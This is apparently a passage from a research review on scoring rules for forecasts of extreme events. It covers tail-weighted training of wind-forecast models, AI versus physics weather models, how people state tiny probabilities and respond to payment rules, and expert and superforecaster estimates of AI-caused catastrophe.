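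They then trained the model on the threshold-weighted CRPS, which is proper. On the test data, this improved the tail score by about 0.8% on average when the threshold was the 80th percentile, and by about 1.3% when it was the 90th. The best gains were about 1.4% and 2.5%, respectively. Calibration in the tail also improved. However, the CRPS over the whole range of wind speeds got worse, by 3.64% for the 90th-percentile version. Larger improvements in the tail usually came with larger losses in the rest of the forecast.

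A perfect model would face no such trade-off, because the true distribution gets the best expected score under every proper rule. But a bell curve with eight coefficients can't match the true distribution of the wind, so some errors remain, and the scoring rule determines where. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* illustrates this with 100,000 simulated outcomes and two imperfect forecasts. One was calibrated overall but wrong in the tail, and the other was right in the tail but wrong lower down. The mixture with the best logarithmic score gave 72% of the weight to the forecast with the wrong tail. Adding the censored likelihood to the score with increasing emphasis moved the mixture towards the forecast with the right tail.

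Wessel and colleagues found two ways to keep most of the improvement in the tail while losing less overall accuracy. The first was to train the model on the ordinary CRPS plus 20 times the threshold-weighted CRPS, which cut the overall loss from 3.64% to 1.58% and kept nearly all the tail improvement. The second was to average the forecasts of two models, each trained on one of the scores. With 60% of the weight on the ordinary model, the average kept most of the gain and avoided most of the loss. A funder could use the mixed score, since it is proper.

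These gains required a lot of data. When Wessel and colleagues trained the model on random sets of stations, the tail score improved consistently only if the set was large enough, and the 90th percentile required more stations than the 80th. Training on a single station brought little benefit. One station has about 640 training days, about 64 of them above the 90th percentile, while all 124 stations together have nearly 8,000 such observations. The gains also didn't extend far beyond the training threshold. Models trained at the 60th, 80th, 90th and 95th percentiles did well at or near their own thresholds, but all of them did worse near the 99th.

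Brehmer and Strokorb proved that no proper score can reliably detect a wrong tail index, but Wessel and colleagues doubt that this matters much in practice. They point out that in a related proof the undetectable forecast might differ from the truth only at levels too extreme to observe. In their simulation with 1,000 outcomes, the ordinary CRPS recovered a distribution's centre well but not its tail index, and the threshold-weighted CRPS did the reverse. This is good evidence that weighting helps to estimate a tail from about 100 observations of it. But a funder asking about catastrophes needs forecasts at levels too extreme to observe, where the theorem still matters.

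### Dutch winds and neural networks

A more flexible model has to make fewer trade-offs between errors. In *Improving Statistical Postprocessing for Extreme Wind Speeds using Tuned Weighted Scoring Rules*, Hakvoort, François and colleagues (2025) compared linear models with neural networks on winter winds in the Netherlands. They had 23,513 training observations and treated winds above 12 metres per second, roughly the top 5%, as extreme.

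The linear models showed the same kind of trade-off as the British ones. Training only on thresholds above 12 metres per second improved the Brier score by up to about 20% for winds above 15 metres per second. That estimate is very uncertain, because only about 1% of the training observations had winds that strong. For moderate winds, the Brier score became as much as 50% worse. A gentler weight reduced both the gain and the loss.

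The best neural networks improved by about 5% on strong winds with no noticeable loss on moderate ones, but the weight function that suited them was almost flat. By its formula, a threshold of 20 metres per second counts only about 1.6 times as much as a threshold of zero. One of the weight functions that suited the linear models makes a threshold of 12 count about 50 times as much as zero. When Hakvoort and colleagues trained the networks with that steep weight, the forecasts became worse at almost every wind speed. They suggest that the networks need information about moderate winds to predict strong ones. A funder therefore can't assume that a weight that helps one kind of forecaster will help another.

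Replacing the linear model with a neural network improved the Brier score by 10% to 15%, two or three times the improvement the networks got from a well-chosen weight. Hakvoort and colleagues therefore advise checking, before tuning a weight, whether the effort would be better spent on improving the model. But in the far tail, above 17 metres per second, the linear model trained only on strong winds had the best score.

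### Training directly for tail calibration

A score rewards a forecast both for being calibrated and for being informative, so training on a weighted score doesn't guarantee calibration in the tail. *Enforcing tail calibration* tests a more direct method, which adds a penalty to the CRPS during training. The penalty grows when strong winds occur more or less often than the model predicted, or when their severity differs from the forecast. The test uses the same 124 British stations, with forecasts 72 hours ahead and a threshold of 12.5 metres per second, about the 97.5th percentile. For comparison, the paper also tests adding the threshold-weighted CRPS instead of the penalty.

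They tried both on a linear model, a neural network that outputs the centre and width of a bell curve, and a generative network that produces simulated wind speeds. The table shows the change relative to training on the CRPS alone, and positive numbers are improvements.

| Model | Added to the CRPS | CRPS | Calibration overall | Calibration in the tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Tail-calibration penalty | −4.77% | −187% | +65% |
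| Linear | Threshold-weighted CRPS | −0.09% | −14% | +45% |
| Neural network | Tail-calibration penalty | −0.12% | −16% | +2% |
| Neural network | Threshold-weighted CRPS | −0.11% | +10% | +49% |
| Generative network | Tail-calibration penalty | −0.98% | −42% | +57% |
| Generative network | Threshold-weighted CRPS | −0.15% | +1% | +49% |

The 187% loss overstates the damage, because the linear model was well calibrated overall to begin with and badly calibrated in the tail. In absolute terms, the tail gained more than the rest lost. Even so, the weighted score was the better choice, because it removed nearly half of the tail error in all three models while barely worsening the CRPS. Penalising errors in severity alone, without checking how often strong winds occurred, severely damaged the forecasts on every other measure, which is another example of the forecaster's dilemma.

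The researchers trained the same neural network 100 times on the ordinary score, CRPS, using the same data and changing only the random numbers used in training. All 100 versions had nearly the same CRPS and good overall calibration. In the tail, some were reasonably calibrated and others were badly wrong, and it was impossible to tell which from their CRPS. Adding the threshold-weighted CRPS in training made the versions much more alike in the tail. If human forecasters are like this, a funder who hires them on their general record will learn little about how well they judge extremes.

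### Comparing AI and physics-based weather models

Meteorologists also use weighted scores to compare finished models, and the choice of score has affected their conclusions about whether AI models can forecast extreme weather. These models typically train on squared or absolute error. Both favour a forecast near the middle of the possible outcomes, so the models tend to predict extremes too rarely.

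*Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* compares GraphCast, an AI model, with a physics model that has a much finer grid, using 32 months of rainfall in the United States. To get probabilities, it treats each model's values in an area around a rain gauge as a set of equally likely forecasts. When the areas were about the same size, the physics model had the better CRPS at every lead time up to 48 hours. When the score counted only thresholds above the 99th percentile, the physics model kept its lead at short lead times but not at longer ones. But when the comparison used only the grid point at each gauge, GraphCast scored better in the tail at every lead time, so the ranking depended on the choice of area as well as on the weight.

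The weight mattered less in a comparison of several AI models across more kinds of weather. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) scored worldwide forecasts for 2020, about 20 million for each variable and lead time. It converted each single-figure forecast into a distribution, based on what had followed higher and lower forecasts from the same model at the same place, and applied the threshold-weighted CRPS at thresholds up to the historical record. The ranking stayed largely the same at every threshold, and the AI models mostly came out ahead. This method measures how much information a forecast contains once a user has corrected the model's habitual errors, so a model that always forecasts heatwaves two degrees too cool isn't penalised. That correction requires a record of many past extremes, which a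 funder doesn't have for catastrophes.

The AI models look less good when forecasts are taken at face value. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, compared three AI models with the European weather centre's physics model on record-breaking heat, cold and wind in 2022. The physics model tended to win when they scored only the records that occurred, as an earlier study had done, but the AI models generally won under weighted scores that also count false alarms. The AI models forecast too few records and mostly erred by missing them, while the physics model forecast more and mostly erred by raising false alarms.

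One of the weighted scores was the upper part of Taggart's split squared error. Suppose the record is 40 degrees. Forecasting 39 when the temperature reaches 41 is a miss, with a penalty of 1 point. Forecasting 41 when it reaches 39 is a false alarm, with a penalty of 3, although both errors are two degrees. The rule still gives a forecaster no reason to misreport the average she expects, but between two imperfect models, it favours the one that seldom predicts records. A funder who fears missed catastrophes more than false alarms should check how heavily a rule penalises each before adopting it. Biegert and colleagues traced most of the differences in score to miscalibration, and found that the models differed much less in their ability to tell likely records from unlikely ones.

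Rankings can also depend on which reconstruction of past weather meteorologists check forecasts against, because reconstructions disagree about extremes. *Beyond the record* (2026) reports two-day forecasts of record heat in 2020 by the same European physics model. The model caught 25% of the records when judged against ERA5, a standard reconstruction, and 68% when judged against the weather estimates it starts from. For temperature records, the AI models did better than the physics model on a combined measure of misses and false alarms under ERA5, but worse under the physics model's own estimates.

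With probabilistic forecasts, the choice of reference had the opposite effect. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* found that, at the highest thresholds, the physics simulations had better Brier scores when ERA5 was the reference, but the AI models had better scores when the reference was the physics model's own estimates. After a statistical correction for errors in the reference data, the AI models scored better against both. Disputes over whether AI caused a particular disaster could similarly change a ranking of forecasters, and there would be far fewer cases from which to estimate a correction.

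### Competitions scored on extremes

*EVA 2019 data competition* (Huser, 2019) describes an open contest at the Extreme Value Analysis conference, where statisticians who study extremes have tested their methods. The contest used the threshold-weighted CRPS to score forecasts of how hot the surface of the Red Sea would be, relative to normal, over whole areas of 50 kilometres' radius for a week at a time. The weight was close to zero at normal temperatures, rose smoothly to one half at 1.5 degrees above normal, and approached one beyond that. The organisers scored each team on 162,000 hidden combinations of place and day.

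Twenty-two teams registered. The winner, from Delft University of Technology, scored 53% better than a benchmark that always forecast the long-run distribution, and 20% better than the team in second place. Two teams submitted their forecasts weeks or months late, and one of them would have won had it met the deadline. Huser warns against reading much into the ranking. The organisers wanted to weight the score towards very extreme temperatures, but so few occurred that they had to choose a milder weight to compare the teams reliably. He calls the choice "highly subjective" and says that other criteria might have produced a different order.

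The organisers of the 2023 contest avoided the shortage of extreme events by simulating the weather of an invented country, Utopia, from distributions they knew. They could then compare each answer with the truth without waiting for extreme events. According to *Extreme value methods for estimating rare events in Utopia* (2023), one task was to find the level that a variable exceeds with a probability of 1 in 60,000. Another was to estimate the chance that 50 places would all pass extreme thresholds together. Seven teams took part in four challenges. The overall winners were Richards, Alotaibi and colleagues, who describe their methods in *Modern extreme value statistics for Utopian extremes* (2023). But Buriticá, Hentschel and colleagues made the most accurate estimates in the two single-variable challenges, as they report in *Modeling Extreme Events* (2024).

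In 2025 the teams' rankings depended on the scoring rule as well as the task. The organisers gave the teams 4 runs of rainfall data, kept another 46 for testing, and used all 50 to work out the true frequency of each extreme event. They scored each team's best estimate by squared error, and its range of uncertainty by a rule that penalises wide ranges and ranges that miss the truth. *Regression modeling of multivariate precipitation extremes under regular variation* (2026), by one of the teams, reports that the team's best estimates came third, sixth and first on the three tasks, while its ranges came seventh, fifth and fifth. It tied for second overall. A funder who wants both a probability and an accurate statement of its uncertainty may therefore have to reward two different skills.

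A funder could use simulated worlds like Utopia to test whether forecasters extrapolate sensibly from ordinary events to extreme ones. The test would measure how well they handle data, but not whether they understand the causes of an AI catastrophe, because nobody knows the distribution from which to simulate one.

### What carries over to events that have never happened

The warning about improper weights applies fully to AI catastrophes, because its proof holds for any forecaster and any event. The gains from proper weights are much less certain to carry over. The wind studies mostly trained on events in the top 20%, 10% or 5% of outcomes, and they pooled thousands of observations. *Enforcing tail calibration* set its threshold at the 97.5th percentile, 12.5 metres per second. A higher threshold would have been preferable, since wind at that speed isn't necessarily damaging, but there was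 too little data. At a single British station, about 64 strong winds were too few for a reliable gain.

If the training data contain no events above the threshold, the lowest tail forecast scores best, so training on the threshold-weighted score alone would lead a model to give the tail a probability of zero. Wessel and colleagues found that models could become badly wrong when there were few or no observations above the threshold. Adding the ordinary CRPS to the training score prevented the worst errors, but a model trained that way estimates the tail almost entirely from ordinary days.

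Unlike these models, a human forecaster can revise her forecast when the record contains no catastrophes, by studying near misses and reasoning about how a catastrophe might happen. A weighted payment might persuade her to do this research even where the same weight could not improve a statistical model. The wind studies can't test this, because their models did no research and had no effort or expense to weigh against the reward.

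## How people state very small probabilities

Unlike a statistical model, which can output 0.1% as easily as 50%, a person has to turn a vague belief into a number. Paying forecasters for accuracy on probabilities below 1% can only help if they can tell small probabilities apart and write down the one they mean. Experiments on students, online workers and the general public give reason to doubt that most people can do either.

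### Percentages against odds

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts) estimated the chances of global disasters. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates. When they were asked for a percentage, their median answers were a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 2% chance that AI would cause it. Both medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts.

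The institute then surveyed people from the same sample again, using a different form. The form first listed ten events with their odds, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning in one's lifetime, and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming US president. Respondents then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median was now 1 in 15 million for human extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The second figure is 600,000 times lower than 2%.

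Nobody can say which answer is closer to the truth. The experiment also doesn't show what caused the change, because the second form both used odds and gave examples of events, some of them extremely unlikely. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* suggested testing the two differences separately. One group would answer in percentages after seeing that lightning kills 0.0003% of people, and another would answer in odds after seeing only common events, such as rolling a five (a 1 in 6 chance).

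The institute tested the effect of the examples by removing the least likely events from the list. Several respondents then chose the lowest number left, according to its research director, Ezra Karger, in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Karger suggests that these respondents may be badly calibrated, or may only have wanted to convey that the risk is very low. On the second reading, "1 in 30 million" meant roughly "as unlikely as anything you have shown me". People can use percentages just as loosely. Karger recalls a podcast in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI and put the chance of extinction at about 15%.

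The odds form may sway the tournament's own participants less. An employee of the institute, replying to readers in a personal capacity, guessed that most experts already had considered views and that superforecasters were more used to probabilities. Another reader answered that even a much smaller effect would matter, such as a thousandfold drop in superforecasters' estimates and a ten-thousandfold drop in experts'. Those drops would bring the two groups' medians for extinction caused by AI, 0.38% and 3%, to about 1 in 300,000 and remove most of their disagreement. When Karger gave the interview, the institute had not yet tried the odds form on either group.

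### Choosing between tiny risks

People's choices can show whether they distinguish tiny probabilities, even if they never state one. In *Human decision making in black swan situations* (Perfors and Van Dam, 2018), 519 online participants received between 3,000 and 7,000 points, worth 10 cents per thousand, and chose between two gambles. For half of them, one gamble carried no risk and the other a small chance of losing everything. For the rest, both gambles could lose everything, one with a chance of 1 in 10,000 and the other with a chance 15 times as high. The riskier gamble offered larger gains. Participants who chose by average payoff would have made the same choice in both halves.

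Participants slightly preferred the safer gamble when it carried no risk, but clearly preferred the riskier one when both could lose everything. A 1 in 10,000 chance of losing everything was enough to make them stop treating the safer gamble as safe, and they then seemed to ignore that the riskier one was fifteen times as likely to lose everything. They also chose a strategy for 2,000 plays in a row, over which the chance of losing everything at least once is 18% with the safer gamble and 95% with the riskier one. Most participants chose the same gamble for every play, and slightly more of them still chose the riskier one.

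The riskier gamble had the better average payoff for anyone with fewer than 5,000 points, so choosing it was not always a mistake. Perfors and Van Dam therefore ran a second experiment with 485 people, in which the chances of loss were ten times higher and the safer gamble was better for everyone. Participants again preferred the riskier gamble for a single play, though less strongly, and showed no clear preference over 2,000 plays, so they were at least partly sensitive to the difference.

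These experiments tested unusually small probabilities. According to Perfors and Van Dam, most laboratory studies of "rare" events use chances of 5% or more, and the smallest they found was about 1 in 200. But the largest possible loss in these experiments was 70 cents, and people who ignore a difference when choosing a gamble may still be able to state it. The result is more relevant to how people would respond to a payment rule, because that is also a choice between gambles.

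### Reference risks and magnified scales

Comparison with a known risk can improve an estimate as well as distort it. Karger asked his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that an American would die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. He then told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, and she revised her guess to 1 in 70,000. The true figure is around 1 in 50,000, so the comparison cut her error from at least twentyfold to less than twofold. One person's answer to one question proves little, but researchers can run a proper test by asking people about small risks whose true size is known and seeing which wording produces the best answers.

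The institute set out such a plan in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Morris, 2023). It wanted to test whether well-paid top forecasters give consistent answers about tiny probabilities, and whether they are accurate in simulated worlds where the researchers know the truth. It also proposed asking forecasters only whether a risk is higher or lower than a reference such as lightning. Part of its motive was the argument that if forecasters can't tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, perhaps society should be extremely cautious and treat a risk they put at 0.000001% as if it were a thousand times larger. By the time of the interview, an experiment led by Pavel Atanasov had collected forecasts from a few hundred people. Karger reported that some ways of asking gave more accurate answers at low probabilities, but warned that the result might not hold up.

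The step size of an answer form limits which small probabilities people can state. Many experiments use a slider from 0 to 100% that moves one percentage point at a time. Under the quadratic rule, a forecaster who believes the chance is below 0.5% does best to choose 0% on such a slider. A magnified scale solves this by giving the same length to each tenfold step, from certainty to 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and so on.

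But the ends of a magnified scale can influence people's answers, as the institute's lists of examples did. If the scale ends at 1 in 10 million, its midpoint is about 1 in 3,000, whereas the midpoint of a percentage scale is 50%. People who choose a number near the middle because they are unsure, or the lowest number to mean "very unlikely", will give answers that depend on where the designer ended the scale. Magnifying one region also leaves less room for the others. Central banks that ask households about inflation often use narrower ranges near their target, which work less well when inflation is high. A funder who fears that the true chance of a catastrophe might be 20% shouldn't give nine-tenths of the scale to probabilities below 1%.

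### Asking for quantities instead

For severity forecasts, the funder can avoid asking for small probabilities by fixing the probability and asking for the loss. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, compared the two approaches with 1,147 people. In one format, participants saw the possible values of a quantity, such as the dollar's price in roubles, divided into five ranges and gave the probability of each. In the other, they gave five quantiles, such as the price that the dollar had a 5% chance of being at or below.

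Quantile answers measured forecasters' skill much more consistently than probability answers. Between the first and last forecasting surveys, individuals' accuracy correlated at 0.58 in the quantile format and 0.26 in the probability format. Accuracy in the three middle surveys explained 66% of the variation in accuracy on the first and last surveys for quantiles, but only 17% for probabilities. Simulations suggested that this is because scores in the probability format bunch together when the outcome is unsurprising. When the outcome is far from what most people expected, only poor forecasters who had put a lot of probability on an extreme range get a perfect score, by luck.

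Quantiles also confused some people, who gave figures that didn't rise from the 5% level to the 95% level. The study didn't test small probabilities, because its most extreme levels were 1 in 20. The quantile-weighted rule described earlier could reward a forecaster for naming the loss that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being exceeded, but she may find that level as hard to imagine as the probability itself. Asking for quantiles can't help with a yes/no question about a catastrophe.

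The order of a series of yes/no questions can also affect the answers. *The prediction order effect* reports six preregistered studies, with 7,955 participants, in which people were more likely to predict an improbable outcome, such as a win for the underdog, later in a sequence of predictions than earlier. Paying them for correct predictions did not remove the effect. They seemed to assume that something unlikely was bound to happen sooner or later, and telling them that the events were independent reduced the effect. The studies covered underdogs, not one-in-a-thousand events, but a funder who asks about 100 separate disasters in a row should probably vary the order.

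### Whether payment improves stated beliefs

The institute has also tested whether bonuses improve forecasts. It divided 1,500 members of the public into three equal groups and gave them short-run questions that it could later check. One group received no reward for accuracy, and another received a bonus under a proper scoring rule. The third received a bonus for predicting what a set of superforecasters would say, a method called reciprocal scoring. Karger reports that the two rewarded groups were about equally accurate and that both did better than the unrewarded group. Reciprocal scoring is attractive for catastrophes because the funder can pay at once instead of waiting for an event that might prevent payment. But the test did not focus on rare events. If superforecasters' own answers depend on whether the form asks for odds or percentages, reciprocal scoring will reward people for predicting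 that effect.

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, summarise earlier laboratory work as showing that payment rules which reward honesty do better than payment rules which don't, and that both do better than no payment. In their own experiments, they found a problem with explaining the rewards.

*The Binarized Scoring Rule* (2013) proposed a form of payment in lottery tickets that gives even people who dislike risk a reason to report honestly. An experiment with students at the University of Pittsburgh tested it. The students were told the chance that a red urn would be selected rather than a blue one, for example two in ten, and only had to repeat that number on a slider. A report of q gave them a chance of 1 − (1 − q)² of winning $8 if the urn was red, and 1 − q² if it was blue. All of them were told that an accurate report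 would maximise their chance of winning, but some groups received more further detail than others. A false report here means any answer other than the stated chance.

| What the group learned about the payment | False reports, all cases | False reports when the true chance wasn't 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Only that accuracy maximises the chance of winning | 21.7% | 20.3% |
| Also a short verbal description of how the draw works | 24.5% | 27.8% |
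| Full figures for every report, plus a calculator for the overall chance of winning | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| Full figures for every report | 41.5% | 52.8% |

The students who saw the full figures tended to move their answers towards 50%, and the average false report was about 17 points from the truth. Another group started with no figures and learned them gradually from feedback. Its rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. Under the quadratic rule, paid in money, false reports were also more common with the figures (39.2%) than without them (25.6%). *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* reanalysed the original data and confirmed the bias towards the centre, but added no new participants.

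The figures made hedging look attractive because a student who reports 50% has a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn it is. Some students later gave this as their reason for staying near the middle. Reporting 70% when the true chance is 80% lowers the overall chance of winning by only one percentage point, worth 8 cents. Risk aversion did not explain the misreporting, since the most risk-averse students were no more likely to misreport. When Danz and colleagues offered the gambles without asking about beliefs, most students still failed to pick the best one.

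The distortion can also hide real disagreement between groups. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known study of confidence in which men rated their chance of winning a contest higher than women did. The gap was 15 percentage points when participants did not see the incentive figures, but it shrank to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant when they did. The same distortion could lead a funder to underestimate how far AI experts and superforecasters disagree.

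None of this tested small probabilities, because the stated chances ran only from 20% to 80%. The pull towards the centre was stronger at the outer values, with reports moving on average about 29% of the way to 50% when the true chance was 20% or 80%, and 15% of the way when it was 30% or 70%. Even the weaker pull would turn a belief of 0.1% into a report of 7.6%. But the pull may not extend that far, since students correctly reported 0% or 100% in 84.5% of cases when the coloured balls they drew proved which urn it was. A belief of 0.1% lies between certainty and the chances tested, and it isn't obvious whether people would treat it as practically zero or as a risk worth insuring against.

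### Consequences for tail-weighted payments

A tail-weighted rule offers the same kind of hedge as the rules in these experiments, but the sums are much larger. Under the beta rule for a funder who would start spending at 0.5%, with $1 million at stake, a forecaster who believes the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1% can report 1% instead. She then gives up about $2,900 if nothing happens and gains about $685,000 if the catastrophe occurs. Under the quadratic rule, the same change costs her $99 and gains her about $17,900. Reporting honestly pays more on average under both rules, but someone who reasons like the students in Pittsburgh will see the higher report as cheap insurance, unless she doubts that anyone would pay after a catastrophe.

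Danz and colleagues' results suggest telling forecasters that honesty pays best and describing the payment in words, without figures. That may work for students who spend an hour on an $8 prize. Only one of the 60 who received no figures asked for the details afterwards. Professional forecasters competing for large sums will want to see the formula, and those who do well over many questions will learn it from their results. The funder could add a calculator, which in the experiment reduced false reports and removed the bias towards the centre, but it helped students who scored highest on a test of reflective thinking the most.

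Weighting also makes payments depend more on the format in which people state their probabilities. Suppose one person answers 2% and another 1 in 30 million, the two medians that the institute obtained from the same sample. If the extinction doesn't happen, the second person earns $400 more under the quadratic rule with $1 million at stake, and about $4,600 more under the beta rule. Part of that difference would come from the form she filled in rather than her knowledge of AI. A funder should therefore first test its forecasters on small risks of known size, and weight small probabilities heavily only for those who can tell 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000.

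The V-shaped rule may be the easiest to express, because the forecaster places the catastrophe above or below the prior, which is the sort of comparison Morris proposed. With a prior of 0.1%, the funder could ask whether the catastrophe is more likely than ten heads in a row from a fair coin, and the forecaster would need no formula or decimal places. A few such questions with reference risks of 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 would place her belief within a range. The experiments on tiny losses and plain gambles show that people often choose badly even with such simple comparisons, but the funder could practise the method on the risks of lightning and bee stings before using it on AI.

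## What forecasting tournaments show about rare and extreme outcomes

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is a better guide than laboratory experiments to what skill and effort can achieve in estimating small probabilities. Its participants had more than four months, and nearly half of them were superforecasters, whereas laboratory volunteers spend about an hour working for a small prize.

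### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022. Rose Hadshar describes it in a post written with the institute. Eighty superforecasters and 89 experts answered questions about AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other threats, some resolving within two years and others only in 2100. Over four stages, they refined their forecasts and reasoning in teams, and each team summarised its members' main arguments. The institute rewarded accuracy and gave prizes for arguments that helped others forecast better. On questions about the years after 2030, it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting one another's answers.

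The table shows the median forecasts for AI. The experts here are only the 30 or so who specialised in AI.

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humans die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| More than 10% of humans die within five years | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 humans remain | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
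| Fewer than 5,000 humans remain | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' probability of extinction by 2100 is eight times the superforecasters', and their probability of extinction by 2030 is 200 times as high. The larger gap would barely affect an ordinary score. If the superforecasters are right about 2030, an expert who says 0.02% loses four cents under the quadratic rule with $1 million at stake.

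Dividing each group's median chance of extinction by its median chance of a catastrophe gives an estimate of how likely the group thought a catastrophe was to end in extinction. The result is 18% for the superforecasters and 25% for the experts. These estimates are rough because the two medians in each group may come from different people. Even so, the groups seem to have disagreed mainly about whether AI would cause a catastrophe, and much less about how bad one would be.

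The median expert put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. When the institute asked both groups how to spend an extra $10,000 on preventing such disasters, both gave AI the largest share.

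The experts were not a representative sample of their fields. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a major threat. One reader suggested that experts willing to spend months debating existential risk with strangers are unusually open to unorthodox ideas, and so more likely to accept arguments for a high risk.

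Four months of discussion barely changed anyone's mind, even though the institute paid for persuasive arguments. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when no result would soon embarrass them. In support, it reports that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. Some participants blamed the format. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single early forecast, then forgetting the details before teammates replied, often more than a week later.

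### How the short-run questions turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute has since reported, in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, that 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Four of them were about AI benchmarks, and AI progressed faster on all four than most forecasters expected. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

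| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, an exam across many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The averages were 9.7% for superforecasters and 24.6% for experts. On climate technology, both groups overestimated progress, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

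Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts in their own fields were almost equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that predicted no change, or one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the number of questions about unlikely events, which did not happen, so the lowest forecasts scored best. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule.

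The institute had hoped that accuracy on short-run questions would show whose long-run forecasts to trust. It found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of any long-run risk, so a funder can't use the accuracy scores to choose between the estimates of 0.38% and 3%.

### What the Olympiad surprise is worth

The experts gave the Olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. Someone who began with even odds on which group had the better probabilities for AI should therefore move to about 79 to 21 in the experts' favour. Multiplying the ratios for all four AI benchmarks would give odds of about 65 to 1, but that treats the results as independent. All four reflect the same fact, that language models improved much faster than most people expected in 2022, so together they are stronger evidence than one result but much weaker evidence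 than four independent ones.

Choosing the Olympiad question because its result was a surprise is another case of the forecaster's dilemma. If perfectly calibrated forecasters gave each of 38 independent events a 2.3% chance, at least one would happen 59% of the time. People who expect rapid change will look best on whichever questions had rapidly changing outcomes, while the climate questions favoured the superforecasters because outcomes there changed slowly.

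Chance affects scores more than most people would guess. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) uses a model tournament of 100 questions, with ten at each true probability from 5% to 95% in steps of ten points. A player who always states the true probability has an expected total Brier score of 16.75, with a standard deviation of about 1.8. When an event with a 5% chance happens, it adds 0.9 to that player's total, almost as much as being wrong by ten points on all 100 questions would add on average (about 1.0). At least one of the ten 5% events happens in about 40% of tournaments.

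Even conclusive evidence that the experts understood AI progress better would settle only part of the disagreement about extinction. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or transform the world to a similar degree, exists by 2070. The superforecasters who answered had earlier given a median estimate of 0.225% for extinction by 2100, and they raised it to 1%. Experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. Assuming the same rapid progress therefore narrowed the gap between the groups only from about ninefold to sixfold. Most of the gap came from different views about what advanced AI would do, which benchmark scores don't test.

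### How AI forecasts have moved since 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys computer scientists, economists, other specialists, superforecasters and members of the public about AI every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the surveys as an attempt to map the full range of views and the reasons behind them. The surveys cover the mechanisms of AI progress and its effects. In one wave, reported in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the institute asked how much AI will speed up AI development.

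Superforecasters have become less sceptical about AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey wave held from 20 April to 11 May 2026, which asked how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. On the survey's scale, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among people who had also answered the question nine months earlier, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06.

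Panellists also forecast the length of software task that AI could complete with 80% success on a benchmark run by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The benchmark measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. The median expert expected AI to reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. For the end of 2026, the median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters, compared with a record of 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Within three weeks, before the survey closed, METR had measured a new model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, close to both forecasts.

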